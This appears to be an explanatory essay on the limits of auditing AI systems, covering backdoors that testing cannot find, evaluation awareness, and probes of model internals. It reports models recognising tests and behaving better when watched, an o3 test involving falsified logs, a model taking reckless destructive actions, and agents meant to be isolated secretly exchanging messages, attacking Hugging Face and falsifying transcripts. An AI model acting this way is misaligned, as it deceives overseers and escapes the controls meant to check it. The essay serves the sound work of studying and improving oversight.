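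In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old model fails 0.5 percent of the time, and a new one has passed 300 trials without a failure. The upper limit for the new model is 1 percent, so a developer who compared the two numbers would keep the old model, even though the trials slightly favour the new one.

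Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the record with what people knew beforehand. This requires some real prior knowledge, because different ways of assuming nothing give different answers. After 3,000 trials without a failure, two common versions of these assumptions give average failure rates of 0.033 and 0.017 percent. Developers may have little prior knowledge about a new kind of model.

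### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Random tests are a poor way to find a failure that someone has hidden. A backdoor is a secret mechanism that lets whoever holds its key change a system's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on the sample of applications that the bank tests, but a dishonest company may have kept a key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few details.

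Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about whether the bank could find out:

- **Testing.** A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input where the altered classifier and the original differ. This holds even if the algorithm can query both.
- **Inspection.** For certain training methods, no efficient algorithm can tell whether a classifier has a backdoor, even with all its parameters and training data.

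An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The result about testing assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Cryptographers believe that forging the signatures used in software updates and online payments would take impossibly long, but nobody has proved it. The result about inspection assumes that other mathematical problems are hard to solve, including some about regular grids of points in many dimensions.

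The bank could run a billion tests on ordinary applications without finding a failure. The rule of three would correctly imply that failures on ordinary applications are very rare, but the company's customers would not send ordinary applications.

These theorems concern a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose. They do not show that ordinary training creates backdoors, or that accidental faults are as hard to find. The result about inspection covers only two fairly simple kinds of model, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, so it does not by itself show that a trainer could hide a backdoor from inspection in a large language model.

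*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a further limit on the threat. In many known attacks, the attacker only adds misleading examples to the training data. If the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of these examples, the training procedure must have learned the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

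The proof assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of inputs that activate the backdoor, which may be hard to get. It also doesn't cover a trainer who tampers with the randomness used in training, as in the result about inspection.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The bank could demand proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure with properly random starting values. The boundary would then enclose the training process as well as the finished model. This defence suits a bank that is buying only computing power, but is much harder to apply if the bank also depends on the company's expertise. The bank could instead add noise to each application, as in randomized smoothing, but it would have to know how large the secret changes could be.

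### A system that recognises the test

A trained system may also respond to clues that testers leave by accident. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that its stronger models are better at noticing invented data, inconsistent responses from software tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour.

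Fluid mechanics has no equivalent problem; water does not behave differently because someone is measuring it. A pressure gauge may disturb the water slightly, but the disturbance follows the same laws as the rest of the flow.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. It scored each model by how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors.

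A model can come to reason about tests more often without being trained on alignment tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve capabilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had reported this result in September 2025. In many of the tests, misaligned behaviour stayed as common or became more common.

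The released version of o3 was harder to interpret. In one test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of capabilities training and release, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and the share of attempts with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Its outputs could be the same in both cases, so it is again hard to infer the model's goals from its behaviour.

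Some developers now look for test awareness inside the model as well as in its text. Anthropic reports the results in the system cards that accompany its new models. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator examined internal readings from each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored how far these readings connected test awareness to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the connection was clear in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

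In the post, cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader therefore can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Infobae describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behaviour in a test called "Respect warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. The models mentioned a test in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases, compared with 5 to 24 percent of the real ones, but they did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases matched the real ones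 only approximately.

Testers usually fear that a model will behave better when it believes it is being tested, and an informal experiment found this effect in Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave the model a task that it could cheat on, and it cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The post describes this as very tentative work done over a couple of days.

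Other findings are more reassuring. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 says that test awareness and reasoning about grading seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. But it also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

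The rule of three shows how much evidence can be lost this way. Suppose the chatbot with 3,000 refusals recognises 90 percent of the tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 refusals are evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the limit rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it recognises every test, the record gives no limit.

### A door without a steward

An analyst can also overlook part of the boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had managed to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

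If an analyst had drawn a control surface around each agent, these messages would have crossed it unrecorded, like the air that left through the top and bottom of the box around the wing. METR says the agents achieved some things together that they could not have achieved alone, so tests of isolated agents would have underestimated what the group could do. The analyst also could not have treated the 1,200 attempts as independent trials.

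If the analyst had drawn the control surface around the whole group, the messages would have been internal, and the analyst could have concentrated on what the group sent out. But the analyst would first have had to discover that the group existed. In the wing example, the engineer could tell from the mass balance that some air was missing. Information is not conserved, so the analyst had no similar balance for messages.

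The agents also interfered with the record. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and some of the communication was missing from its data. METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says that none of the removed details were important to its conclusions, except where noted.

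### What does opening the box add?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a system's inputs and outputs. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- black-box access, in which the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs;
- grey-box access, which adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs;
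- white-box access to everything inside, including the parameters and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes, with permission to train the system further;
- outside-the-box access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to black-box access. It calls such access the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that black-box methods work for any kind of model and avoid some risks of stronger access. It also says that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Evaluation awareness makes that guarantee hard to accept for current language models.

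White-box access helps auditors find rare failures. An auditor can use gradients, as training does, to find changes to an input that make a failure more likely. Casper and colleagues say that such searches are more efficient than black-box ones. But a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. For the models covered by the theorem about inspection, no efficient examination of the parameters would reveal the backdoor.

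For an unrecorded flow, outside-the-box access may matter more than access to the agents' parameters. METR's investigators learned about the messages from records that OpenAI gave them. They could not have learned from the parameters who had written to whom.

The case for looking inside a system is strongest when the system may be responding to the test itself. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of six models. In every model, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts with a score above 70 percent, where guessing would score 50.

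Researchers can also change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This is good evidence that the method can work, because they knew in advance what the hidden behaviour was.

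With an ordinary model, nobody knows the true answer that a check should give. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing signs of test awareness inside the model made it somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions. The model might therefore be less safe in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the researchers would have switched off a safeguard that also works in real use.

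Internal evidence may also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and internal analyses indicated it was aware that they were transgressive. A record of the actions alone would not have established whether the model was aware of this.

### Internal readings have errors of their own

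*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows both the value of internal readings and a reason to doubt them. It divides the model's turns in an audit as follows:

| What the text and the internal readings showed | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness of a test | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the internal readings only | 6.5% |
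| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

Excluding unclear turns, an auditor who read only the text would have found awareness of being tested in 1.1 percent of turns, while the internal readings showed it in 6.8 percent. But when the model openly mentioned a test, the internal readings showed awareness only about a quarter of the time. Either the method missed most of these cases, or the model can write about tests without being in the state the method detects.

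A probe may also detect something other than awareness. If all the test prompts were multiple-choice questions and all the real ones were conversations, a probe that responded only to lettered options would separate them perfectly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, investigates whether format partly explains apparent awareness. Li and colleagues found a related problem with their black-box method. Which model had produced the real conversations accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

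Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 90 percent of deceptive answers and 1 percent of honest ones. Among a million answers, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be real. An auditor who investigates the alarms still has to decide whether each flagged answer was deceptive.

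Examining a model's internals doesn't remove the sampling problem either. A probe reads activations only for the inputs that someone runs, so it gives no direct evidence about activations for other inputs.

A developer might want to train the model until the probe stops raising alarms. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this could make the model better at avoiding detection. The probe's reading would then be another proxy, and a low reading would no longer be good evidence that the problem was gone.
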